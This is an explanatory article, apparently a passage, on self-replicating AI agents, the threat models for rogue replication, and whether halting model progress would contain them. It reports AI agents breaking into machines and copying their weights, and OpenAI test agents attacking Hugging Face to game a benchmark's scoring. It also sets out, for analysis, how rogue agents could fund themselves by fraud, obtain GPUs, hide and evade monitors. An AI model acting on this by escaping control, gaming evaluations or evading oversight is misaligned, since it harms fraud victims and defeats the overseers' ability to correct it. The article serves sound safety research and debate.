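# Self-replicating AI agents and why halting model progress may not contain them

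## What it means for an AI agent to copy itself, and what halting progress could mean

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on a computer by running commands, reading and writing files, browsing the web, and keeping notes during long tasks. Self-replication means that the agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. If each copy can do the same, a population of agents can build up across many computers, and switching off the original machine no longer stops them. Some people who worry about advanced AI want developers to halt progress on stronger models. Whether that would contain agents that can already copy themselves depends on what the copying involves and what kind of halt they mean.

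### What has to be copied

A working copy needs four things. The weights are by far the largest. They are the file of numbers, called parameters, that the model learns in training. The file's size is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes, so a model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each fills about a terabyte. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents tested at Palisade Research had to move about 119 gigabytes to copy one mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

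That file does nothing on its own. Inference software, which runs trained models, loads it into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs) and uses it to turn input into output. Another program, called the agent harness or scaffolding, is built around the model. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of available actions, and the model writes its next action as text. The harness then carries out that action, adds the result to the running record and sends the record back to the model. The last item is the instructions, often no more than a page of text, which give an otherwise idle copy a job that may include making the next copy.

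An agent cannot copy its hardware, so each copy needs a machine with enough GPU memory to hold the weights. The 119-gigabyte model needed two data-centre GPUs.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) define self-replication as an agent creating "a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functionality. "Running" means that the copy can answer requests, so moving the files is not enough. "Separated" means that it keeps working after the original is gone. A copy without the same functionality may be unable to replicate in turn. This definition assumes that the agent already has access to the target machine. Air and colleagues also required their agents to break into the target first, so success rates under the two definitions are not interchangeable. When each copy goes on to make further copies,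 researchers call the process chain replication and each step a hop. The older computer security term "worm" refers to malware that copies itself from computer to computer without human action.

The separation requirement rules out many of the best-known commercial models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access to them. If an agent built on such a model copies its harness and instructions to a new machine, the copy still calls the same server. Pan and colleagues point out that the agent and its replica both stop when the company shuts that server down, so they worked mainly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An agent built on an open-weight model can copy the weights too, so the model's developer can't stop the copy by shutting down a server.

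The line between closed and open models can blur. If a closed model's weights are stolen or leaked, it becomes something close to an open model. An agent that reaches its model through a company can also install someone else's open weights on the new machine. Air and colleagues had Claude and GPT models do this because those models could not transfer their own weights. The result is strictly a successor, not a copy, but if the installed model is about as capable as the original, the difference may not matter much to whoever has to remove it.

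### Three things called self-replication

The dispute over whether a halt could contain replication is mainly about agents copying their weights, because a copy with its own weights and hardware can keep running without relying on anyone else's service. The word "replication" is also used for two other things.

One is copying a persona. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax posted in March 2026, deals with agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that became very popular early that year. A small set of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguishes one such agent from another. That is less than a two-millionth of the 119 gigabytes above. In the essay's example, an owner tells her agent to copy itself. The agent rents a server on her account, installs the framework there, copies its text files across and starts the new instance. All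 of this is technically easy. The agent doesn't need to copy the model, because both instances send their requests to a model provider.

Persona replicators thus depend on more outsiders than weight replicators. The provider can block their requests, the hosting company can close the server, and someone may be able to cut off the money. But the agent can change providers or switch to an open-weight model, and with an open-weight model the two kinds of replication start to merge. The text files can also change from copy to copy, so that the versions best at spreading become more common. eggsyntax expects persona replication to arrive sooner and do less harm than weight replication, and compares it to computer viruses. Personas may also be able to move between models. In the *Persona self-replication experiment*, a persona running on a specially trained version of OpenAI's GPT-4o directed its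 own transfer to the ordinary GPT-4o and then to Llama, another company's model.

Agents could also copy themselves inside an AI company. Developers run large numbers of agents on their own machines, and an agent there could start more instances that no employee has approved. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, looked for this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the term "rogue deployment" for agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". The weights need not leave the company, since the extra instances can use the computers that already hold them. The company can therefore end a rogue deployment by switching off its own hardware, provided it notices. However, unapproved instances could be a step towards getting the weights out.

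### Ability, inclination and who starts it

Most tests measure either an agent's capability, meaning whether it can replicate if it tries, or its propensity, meaning whether it tries without being told to. Kinniment and colleagues, for example, tested capability, so when a model refused a task, the human overseers overrode the refusal and let it continue. A test like that measures how far an agent gets when instructed, but not how often it would try unprompted. Conversely, an agent that tries to copy itself in a staged scenario may be unable to do so on a real network.

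Air and colleagues distinguish the deliberate launch of a replicating agent, for instance by criminals or a state, from replication that an agent begins on its own initiative. Someone who launches an agent only needs it to obey, and if its weights are open, they can train away its refusals. An agent that starts on its own and runs on a closed model must first get the weights off the company's servers or find a substitute. Some cases fall in between, such as an agent that copies itself without being asked because a shutdown would interrupt a long task a person gave it.

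Whether a replicating agent was released on purpose or escaped may soon stop mattering for containment. A person who launches one can lose control of it as completely as a company whose agent escaped, and METR's term "rogue replication" covers any population of AI agents that replicates outside anyone's control. In 1988, someone lost control of a much simpler self-replicating program in a similar way.

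### From the Morris worm to company policies

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released an experimental self-copying program from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Within hours it had reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to *The 1988 Morris worm, the internet's first cyberattack*, an account from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Morris soon saw that it was spreading faster than he had intended. He and a friend sent anonymous instructions for killing it, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the instructions arrived too late. Students at Berkeley wrote a patch. Some organisations wiped their machines or stayed off the internet for as long as a week.

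Morris's program was a fixed piece of code that relied on flaws in particular systems, and it could not invent a new approach once administrators had closed them. The worry about AI agents is that they might. But the arithmetic of spread is the same for both. Suppose each copy makes *b* new copies a day on average, and defenders remove a share *d* of the population each day. A population that starts at N₀ then stands, after *t* days, at

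N(t) = N₀ · e^((b − d)t)

The difference *b* − *d* is the net growth rate, and the population grows only while it is above zero. In a hypothetical example where *b* is 0.2 per day and *d* is 0.1 per day, the population doubles about every week. If *d* rises to 0.25, the population halves about every two weeks, even though each agent still copies itself at the same rate. The formula doesn't account for the shortage of suitable machines that a real population would eventually face.

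Self-replication was on the list of dangers for language models by early 2023. OpenAI told the UK AI Safety Summit later that year that outside testers had checked GPT-4 for it before the public release. The fuller concept came from Kinniment and colleagues at METR, then recently renamed from ARC Evals, who introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. In their definition an agent is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

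- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into more computing power;
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy has failed and take up another.

ARA requires much more than copying. An agent might install itself perfectly on a machine that researchers give it and still be unable to pay for the next one. But ARA does not require the agent to be able to escape from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left escape out deliberately because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had leaked or stolen the weights, in which case the agent would have nothing to escape from. The agents they built on 2023 models completed only the easiest of twelve tasks, all of which the team thought were easier than ARA itself.

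AI companies quickly began treating the idea as a danger sign. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set out safety levels with increasingly strict precautions, and early signs of autonomous replication in the lab were enough to place a model at level 3. The provisional description of level 4 included a model that could replicate and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included in its highest level of autonomy risk a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild". Both companies have since given replication a lower priority in their policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still lists ARA as a research area and defines it to cover replication "when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative".

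### Four meanings of "halting progress"

The narrowest halt stops one model. A company that notices something alarming about a system it is training or keeping in-house can pause the training, lock the weights away or delete them. Anthropic's 2023 policy provided for all three. If a model passed the next danger level during training, staff were to lock down access to the weights immediately, and senior people were to meet and decide whether the danger merited deletion. Such a step can be very effective against that model as long as the company still controls every copy, but it doesn't affect anyone else's models.

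In a unilateral halt, one developer or one country stops training stronger models while others continue. A national law that binds every company in the country is still unilateral if companies abroad carry on. OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for a conditional unilateral halt, in which the company is to stop further development if a model reaches a "Critical" threshold in a tracked area before the company has specified adequate safeguards. The standard objection to unilateral halts is displacement, meaning that leading development shifts to whoever did not stop. Anthropic cited this problem in 2026 when it gave up a commitment to hold its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it added that this situation had not yet arisen.

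In a coordinated halt, all the leading developers or countries stop together, with some way to check that the others have stopped too. This is meant to remove the problem of displacement, but it requires agreement on what counts as a stronger model, who has to take part and who inspects. Like a unilateral halt, it applies to training. Unless the agreement goes further, models that already exist when it takes effect stay in use, and an agent can copy itself using inference alone.

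Withdrawing models that are already public is a separate step, and its effect depends on how the developer released them. A company that serves a model from its own machines can turn the service off, and every agent that relies on it then stops or has to find another model. A developer that released open weights can take down the download page and ask other sites to do the same, but people who have already saved the files can keep running them on suitable hardware.

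## The view that replicating agents could cause a catastrophe

The most detailed case that loose, self-copying agents could cause a catastrophe is *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR published in November 2024. They followed one scenario from the first loose agent to large-scale harm, looking at each stage for something that would reliably stop agents of roughly human ability, and found nothing. METR has since given the scenario a lower priority, but people who worry about replication still make much the same argument.

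A catastrophe could be unlikely even if no single barrier is decisive, because the scenario requires agents to get loose, earn money, obtain computing power, multiply, avoid shutdown and then do large-scale harm. If each of these six stages had an independent 70 percent chance of success, all six would succeed about 12 percent of the time. The actual probability would be higher than this calculation suggests if success at one stage makes success at others more likely, as it probably does. For example, an agent that can commit fraud without getting caught can probably also rent a server.

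### From one loose agent to many

Clymer and colleagues assumed that capable weights would eventually leave their developer's control, because the developer publishes them, someone steals them or an agent copies them out. After that, only one person needs to tell an agent to survive and spread, so a barrier at this stage would have to stop everyone who has the weights. Escape by the agent itself is the least established of these routes. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) lists agents breaking into other people's systems and out of their own confinement as things that have already happened, but treats full escape as hypothetical. The scenario doesn't depend on escape, since theft or open release would have the same effect.

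A loose agent then needs an income. METR's main example was business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a supplier or senior manager to trick a company into paying money into the wrong account. The work is mostly research and persuasive writing, which suits a language model. Banks and police obstruct this fraud, but human criminals succeed often enough to make a living, and Clymer and colleagues saw no reason why agents of similar ability could not. METR estimated that agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5 percent of this market.

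Turning the money into GPUs looks harder, because an AI agent can't sign a contract in its own name and a seller who knew what it was could refuse. Clymer and colleagues expected agents to get round this by working through people and companies. Wijk had made the case at more length in a forum comment earlier in 2024. He argued that large numbers of GPUs around the world, from gaming cards to data-centre models, are untracked, that many sellers ask buyers few questions, and that other countries might not follow if the United States and its allies tightened their rules. But he also expected that the world could shut rogue agents out of most GPUs, and that their position would get worse as governments and manufacturers handled new chips more carefully.

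Once an agent has hardware, multiplying is mostly a matter of copying files, so money limits the population. Suppose, for simplicity, that each agent occupies one rented GPU and earns 10% more than the rent. Ten agents can pay for an eleventh, and if they reinvest every month, the population doubles in a little over seven months. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, described a similar threshold, which is whether an agent can consistently earn enough each hour to cover the cost of its GPU.

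METR's own researchers disagreed about whether agents that only just pass this sort of threshold would ever reach a dangerous scale. Small changes could stop their growth. In the example above, a 10 percent rise in rent would wipe out the surplus, and a police effort that removed one agent in eleven every month would bring net growth down to zero. One of the people who replied to Segerie also pointed out that companies will run the same kinds of agent for profit. They will bid down the price of the work and bid up the price of computing until a rogue agent has no surplus left.

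That argument is good against agents that do honest work on rented machines, but much weaker against agents that steal. An agent that commits fraud does not have to offer competitive prices, and an agent on a hijacked machine pays no rent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype worm that ran its model on the machines it had taken over, so hijacking is no longer only a theoretical possibility.

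Clymer and colleagues judged that authorities would plausibly struggle to shut down a large population of agents spread over many hidden sites. Wijk pictured dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each organised differently enough that finding one would not lead investigators to the rest. He compared them to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have been very hard to eliminate even when states spent heavily on it. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because insurgents usually have sympathisers who shelter them, whereas a rack of GPUs needs electricity, an internet connection and somebody willing to house it.

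### What 5 percent of email fraud would buy

METR used 10,000 H100 equivalents as a rough threshold for a dangerously large population of agents. An H100 equivalent is hardware with the same computing power as one H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia. We can use current figures to check whether the email fraud example reaches that threshold.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3, put reported losses from business email compromise at $3 billion in 2025, and the news site CyberScoop gives the figure as almost $3.05 billion. For the price of computing, Clark quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote in 2026 that $250,000 a year would be 15 times the going rate for an H100. That implies about $16,700 a year, or $1.90 an hour. So:

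0.05 × $3.05 billion ≈ $152 million a year

$152 million ÷ $16,700 ≈ 9,100 H100s

The agents would fall just short of METR's mark, and would reach it with a share of 5.5 percent. The number of agents depends on the model. The 119-gigabyte model in Palisade Research's tests needed two data-centre GPUs, so 9,100 GPUs would hold about 4,500 copies. Wijk once worked through a set-up of 160 H100s for a far larger model of about 10 terabytes, and 9,100 GPUs would hold only 57 copies of a model that size. But one loaded copy can serve many agents at once, so even 57 could support a sizeable workforce.

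The answer moves a great deal when the inputs change:

| Assumption | H100s the income would rent |
|---|---|
| 5% of email fraud at $16,700 per GPU per year | 9,100 |
| 1% of email fraud | 1,800 |
| 0.1% of email fraud | 180 |
| 5%, but half the money goes to middlemen or gets frozen | 4,600 |
| 5%, but an H100 costs $250,000 a year | 610 |
| 5% of investment fraud ($8.6 billion in 2025, per IC3) | 26,000 |

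Each input is a simple multiplier, so most of the uncertainty in the result comes from the least certain input, the 5 percent share. That figure is a supposition, and there is no data from which to estimate it. It could be 20 percent or practically nothing, depending on how agents fare against human fraudsters and banks that also use AI. The other inputs are better known. The loss figure comes from complaints and is probably too low, because many victims never report their losses, and the rental price is a market rate.

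The next weakest point is how much of the stolen money the agents would keep. According to CyberScoop, most email fraud uses wire transfers, which banks can sometimes freeze or recall if the victim notices quickly. Investment scams mostly use cryptocurrency, which is harder to freeze or recall.

Patel expects the price in the $250,000 row if a single H100 can do the work of a human software engineer, but rogue agents running a model that good could also earn far more per GPU. The high price would mainly be a problem for agents running weaker models, which would be bidding against the owners of better models.

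In defence of METR's example, email fraud is only one source of income. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that total cybercrime losses reported to the FBI passed $20 billion for the first time in 2025. Renting 10,000 H100s for a year costs about $167 million, less than 1 percent of those losses. Raising that sum across all of cybercrime seems more feasible than raising it from email fraud alone, which would require a 5.5 percent share.

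### How many copies could become a catastrophe

A population of agents running on 10,000 H100s would be a costly nuisance. Causing a catastrophe usually takes more than replication, as the most careful holders of this view admit. Wijk wrote that the skills needed to survive and spread would not by themselves let agents take over or do significant damage. He thought agents would probably need considerably greater abilities, many more resources, or an existing position inside something like the military to do that.

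Of the possible routes to catastrophe, mass cybercrime requires the least beyond replication itself. The agents in METR's scenario already fund themselves through fraud, and more copies can carry out more attacks at once. Many targets are also poorly defended. A commenter on *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer Derelict, guessed that a worm using only known attack methods could compromise around half of American organisations. Even if the guess is right, many separate break-ins would cost a lot of money but would not necessarily amount to a catastrophe. A catastrophe would require many essential services to fail together. One participant in the 2024 debate imagined an event as bad for the digital world as a major solar flare, with the banking system down and nearly every connected device potentially compromised.

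Replicating agents could also help people who want to do harm. A company that serves a model can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts, but a rogue population of agents could sell its services to anyone, including someone planning a biological attack. The added danger depends on what the model knows about biology, which is separate from how well it copies itself, and on whether the customer could have managed without the agents. If the weights are public, a competent group can run the model itself and gains little from a rogue seller. The added danger is larger when the agents run on stolen weights that few others have, or when the customer lacks the hardware or skill.

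Attacks on infrastructure need a harmful goal and specialised ability as well as replication. Derelict points out that the agents in the prototype worm had no purpose except to copy themselves, but that whoever releases a worm could just as easily tell it to prefer hospitals or energy networks, or to spend part of its stolen computing power on destroying data. Such an order may be hard to carry out, because switching off a power grid takes knowledge that breaking into an office network does not.

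The last route is slower, but many who hold this view find it the most worrying. A population that survives has machines, money and hidden copies of itself. When somebody releases a stronger open-weight model, the agents can install it. A more capable system that escapes later might also be able to use these resources. Early agents would therefore not have to be very dangerous to matter, as long as they survived. METR similarly treats rogue replication as one of two precursors to a serious risk of AI takeover, along with AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold.

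### The 2024 forum debate

Segerie, who works at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, centred his argument on persistence. He posted his essay on the AI Alignment Forum on 31 May 2024, some months before METR's analysis appeared, and it drew unusually substantial replies.

He distinguished agents that can copy themselves but adapt poorly from agents that adapt fully, including by hiding and resisting shutdown. He expected the poor adapters to be rather stupid and thought society could stop them if they caused enough trouble. Once agents adapted fully, he thought it would be too late to stop them. People would already have saved the weights all over the world. Shutting down the internet would halt the deliveries that feed cities, and the agents would only need to survive in one place to spread again.

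According to this argument, the copies best at hiding and resisting removal would then come to dominate through natural selection, even if nobody intended it. Segerie stressed that selection would act on the agents' goals as well as their skills. He estimated a 60 percent chance that this would start a gradual, irreversible loss of control. He did not expect the first replicating agents to kill anyone in particular, but he feared the generation after them and wanted an international non-proliferation treaty before they arrived.

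Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought the threat was overrated. He replied that rogue agents would be "operating at the fringes of human society" and constantly evading attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading AI companies while using far less computing power, and if they became rich enough to matter, they would attract police attention. He thought a superintelligent system could manage all this, but he was much more worried about the millions of copies of models closer to human ability that people would deploy on purpose, some of them in very sensitive jobs. He also said that researchers had introduced autonomous replication mainly as a benchmark, a measurable stand-in for other dangers, and that others had then mistaken it for a threat in itself.

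Replies to Ngo disputed different steps of this argument. One objection was that agents good at hacking could steal the companies' research instead of having to match it. Another was that they might not be short of computing power if they took it from other people's machines. One commenter found it plausible that humanity would hunt down every autonomous AI, but put the chance of such a cautious response at only about 60 percent. Ngo suggested that governments would find it hard to stop the agents' crimes but fairly easy to stop them paying for computing. Someone replied that he had rented 24 H100s the week before without an identity check.

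Another participant agreed with Ngo that replication was not compelling on its own, but thought it would matter a lot if the world wanted to slow AI development down. He estimated that fairly powerful agents in the wild might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20 percent less likely to work. Ngo replied that if the world could agree on a slowdown, it could also agree to limit the agents' access to computing power.

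Wijk defended a deliberately narrow claim, that rogue AIs of about human level "might be difficult to fully shut down" even if governments worked hard together to do it. He said he was not predicting that they would control 5 percent of the world's GPUs, or claiming that fairly dumb agents copying themselves into a disaster should be a main concern. He and Ngo were therefore closer than the thread might suggest, since Wijk's strongest points are about whether any agents would survive a shutdown effort and Ngo's are about whether the survivors would matter. Segerie's position depends on agents surviving, the survivors mattering, and selection having enough time to work. This makes it the boldest of the three and the hardest to test in advance.

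### Who holds the view in 2025 and 2026

METR still used the scenario when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, but did not think it was close. It rated models by the length of the software tasks they complete half the time, measured in human working time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached about 2 hours 40 minutes, and a deliberately aggressive projection gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even that would be too little for agents that had to acquire and defend resources while fraud teams and police worked against them. It noted that agents that solved hour-long programming problems also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR considered rogue replication within six months "very unlikely", a forecast that expired in spring 2026.

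That summer the worry spread well beyond specialists because agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how a benchmark scored their answers. By Derelict's account, OpenAI had deployed tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 took part directly. The agents had fixed budgets and stopped when these ran out. Derelict's essay starts from the question of what would have happened if they could have copied themselves. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes researchers as especially alarmed that runaway bots had reached the internet and, at least once, coordinated with one another there.

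Some of those voicing the concern work at the companies that build the models. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in August 2026 that some agents might end up "living off of infrastructure and self-replicating autonomously, beyond human control". He suggested that people may have to release defensive agents to act as the internet's white blood cells. By the end of October, Anthropic was warning that self-replicating AI would arrive soon, although *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) found the threat less novel than it seems.

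Many people expect AI agents to replicate but don't expect a catastrophe. A commenter on Derelict's essay gave AI-driven worms a 20 percent chance of appearing by the end of 2026 and an 80 percent chance of being in the wild by the end of 2027. The commenter thought they would be mostly a curiosity, a major hassle for their victims but perhaps not much more damaging than conventional attacks.

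## The view that replication is a lesser or ordinary threat

People who think the worry about self-replicating AI is overdone tend to make three claims. The first is that a catastrophe is improbable because it would need so many conditions to hold at once. The second is that an agent able to meet all those conditions would be dangerous in more direct ways, so replication is the wrong thing to measure. The third is that replicating AI is a new kind of malware, which ordinary security work can handle. The claims are independent. For example, someone could expect AI worms to be common and still think they will be no worse than other worms.

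### Too many conditions

To cause a catastrophe, a replicating agent would need a motive to replicate, a way to escape its developer's control, resources to run on, and the ability both to evade people trying to remove it and to do harm on a huge scale. Suppose a sceptic gives the motive a 10 percent chance and each of the other four conditions 24 percent. Multiplying them gives 0.1 × 0.24⁴ ≈ 0.0003, or about one in 3,000.

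In 2025 most of the evidence supported the sceptics. That August METR found that further incremental development of models like OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to rogue replication, and in November it reached the same conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Much of the reasoning was about reliability. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, but it reached 80 percent only on tasks that take a person 26 minutes. An agent in hiding would need to fail less often than that, because one mistake with a bank or a hosting company might expose it. If it had to complete twenty jobs in a row to survive, with an 80 percent chance of success at each, it would survive about 1 percent of the time.

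METR also listed tasks that agents would probably still fail more often than not by April 2026, even on its aggressive projection. One was setting up a language model to keep running through hardware failures, which a replicating agent would have to do for itself. But the forecast has since expired, and it assumed that progress would stay on trend. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified.

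The second *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026, some months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It similarly concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

The multiplication itself is the weakest part of the argument, because general ability affects four of the five conditions. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that agents become highly capable and then meet each of those four conditions 80 percent of the time. Otherwise they stay weak and meet each one 10 percent of the time. Taken singly, each condition still has a 24 percent chance. But the chance of all four together is

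0.2 × 0.8⁴ + 0.8 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.082

which is about 25 times the 0.0033 that comes from multiplying 0.24 by itself four times.

A person who launches an agent on purpose removes two more obstacles. The launcher supplies the motive, and if the weights are open or stolen, the agent has no developer to escape from. With the same invented numbers, the chance of a catastrophe becomes:

| | Conditions independent | Conditions linked by general ability |
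|---|---|---|
| Agent must start and escape by itself | 0.03% | 0.8% |
| A person launches it | 1.4% | 10% |

The bottom row assumes that somebody launches such an agent. None of these figures is an estimate of the real risk. They show that a sceptic's modest odds on individual conditions are compatible with totals that differ by a factor of roughly 300, so the length of the list is very weak evidence about the overall risk.

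Sceptics can fairly reply that general ability also helps the defenders. If agents become very good at fraud and hacking, banks and security teams will have very good agents too, so evasion may get harder just as the other conditions get easier. Multiplication leaves out this link as well, and including it would lower the figures in the right-hand column. A person who launches an agent also leaves a trail for the police, and cannot give a model the ability to do catastrophic harm if the model lacks it. The sceptics' case is strongest on that last condition, and even Wijk granted them the point.

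### Whether replication is the right thing to measure

An agent that could fund itself through fraud and outwit security teams could presumably do something worse than copy itself. Ngo made a related point in the 2024 forum debate when he said that people had mistaken a benchmark for a threat. The point is stronger now because AI companies run so many agents on their own systems. An agent inside a company already has computing power and may be helping to train its successors. It could do lasting damage by sabotage, while an escaped agent would first have to find computers to run on.

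METR's work reflects the lower priority it gives rogue replication. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR described tracking whether AI tools are speeding up AI research as "a top priority". That November, it still counted rogue replication as one of its two precursors to an AI takeover, but added that sabotage inside AI companies or other institutions that rely heavily on agents might contribute to a takeover without either precursor.

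METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a test of that danger. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same. This work is about agents that misbehave where they are already running, and it hardly addresses whether they could survive elsewhere.

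Replication tests are still useful. An agent that can't keep itself running probably can't do much harder things either, so a failure is reassuring about other threats too. METR reasoned this way in 2025 when it judged that the overall risk of an AI takeover was likely to be low if systems could neither replicate on their own nor greatly accelerate AI research. A pass is harder to interpret, because a model might be good at renting servers and bad at everything else needed to cause a catastrophe, or the other way round.

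A replication test can also help people who disagree about AI risk, provided they agree beforehand on what a result would mean. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and AI experts. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The institute asked them to find questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The best question was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

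Theoretical arguments had not persuaded the sceptics, but a demonstration might. The concerned participants would worry somewhat less if years of progress passed without one. Neither group expected to change its view much. By the study's estimate, answering one of the top questions would close about 5 percent of the gap between them, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty. That question combined three abilities, so an agent that copied itself onto a machine that researchers had provided would not have settled it.

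### A new kind of malware

Worms have copied themselves across the internet since 1988, and defenders have decades of practice against them. Defenders patch flaws, restrict what each program may do, watch for odd traffic, take down servers and sometimes arrest the people responsible. An AI agent has to use the same networks and machines as any other intruder. In some ways it is easier to spot than older malware, because it may have to move a hundred gigabytes of weights and then keep expensive GPUs busy.

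Security researchers quoted in news reports in 2026 expected more trouble from criminals using AI than from models operating on the internet by themselves. Criminals' financial incentives support this view. A criminal wants stolen money to arrive in a particular account, and an agent that nobody controls might spend it on more copies of itself or attract the police. Most criminals are therefore better off with an agent they can control. This reasoning doesn't cover people who want to cause destruction, or careless people like Robert Morris.

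OpenAI's response to a real incident gives the malware view some support. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI then tightened its sandboxing (confining a program to a closed environment), network access and permissions. A security team would take much the same steps after any break-in. But OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, and companies do not usually pause development of their main product because of ordinary malware.

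The comparison with older worms is weakest where it relies on patching. Unlike the Morris worm, an agent that meets a patched machine can look for another way in, so defenders would have to keep finding and closing holes at least as fast as the agents found them. They may manage it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed that stronger safeguards for AI that could automate sophisticated cyberattacks might turn out to be unnecessary, partly because defenders could use similar abilities.

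Even if the malware view is right, self-replicating agents could still do substantial damage. Cybercrime already costs Americans billions of dollars a year despite ordinary security, and a new kind of malware could add a good deal to that without causing a catastrophe.

### How replication moved down company safety policies

Sceptics can reasonably point out that Anthropic and OpenAI now give replication a lower priority, but the companies' reasons do not amount to a claim that it is harmless.

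In 2023 Anthropic named only two general sources of catastrophic risk, misuse and "autonomy and replication". Its replication threshold was a 50 percent success rate on a set of test tasks, with nobody trying to stop the model. A model that passed would require the stronger safeguards of level 3. Yet Anthropic thought such a model would be unlikely to last long in the real world, or to get past even simple security and steal its own weights. It was more concerned that somebody else might steal them, which would create a small risk that later improvements would enable the model to survive and spread. So the threshold was an early warning from the beginning, set below the level at which Anthropic expected replication itself to be dangerous.

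Version 2 of the policy, in October 2024, turned the threshold into a checkpoint: reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these capabilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for level 3 protection. In the same update, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development.

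By May 2025 Anthropic had almost dropped replication from the checkpoint. It defined the checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and mentioned autonomous replication only in brackets, as another capability that might deserve similar attention. Models were already getting close to that range, and six months later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do tasks at the lower end of it, though with only a 50% chance of success.

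Version 3 removed the checkpoint in February 2026. The version that took effect in July has four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite were not specific to replication. It said that fixed capability levels had proved more ambiguous than it expected and that one company could not meet the hardest requirements alone.

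The new thresholds still cover some of the same risks. The one on misaligned AI applies to systems that could carry out sabotage with irreversible effects, and Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies. This is consistent with the view that an agent capable of replicating would have more direct ways to do harm, but less consistent with Anthropic's warning in autumn 2026 that self-replicating AI would arrive soon.

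OpenAI placed replication at its highest level of autonomy risk in 2023, then moved it to a research category in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes such categories as areas that could pose risks of severe harm but "do not yet meet our criteria to be Tracked Categories". OpenAI said it was still working on threat models and better tests for them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disliked the change. He described OpenAI as arguing that the risk was not mature enough to track and that replication counted only when some other danger accompanied it. He thought the first claim was clearly untrue, because a new set of replication tests called RepliBench had just shown models coming close to replicating themselves. The second claim is harder to dismiss, since it restates the sceptics' point about harmful ability. By August 2026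 OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

A company's decision to drop a threshold is limited evidence about the danger, because the company also bears the cost of the safeguards the threshold would require. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause training on a model that crossed the replication threshold until the level 3 protections were ready. OpenAI's 2025 commitment to stop development at a "Critical" level applies only to tracked areas. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy and OpenAI's 2025 framework, neither company would have to stop training a model solely because it could replicate.

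## The view that halting model progress would not contain replication

Suppose that all the leading developers did stop training stronger models. An agent that could already copy itself would carry on, because it needs no further training to do so. People who find this persuasive conclude that a halt would not contain replication even if every country joined it. The argument has five premises:

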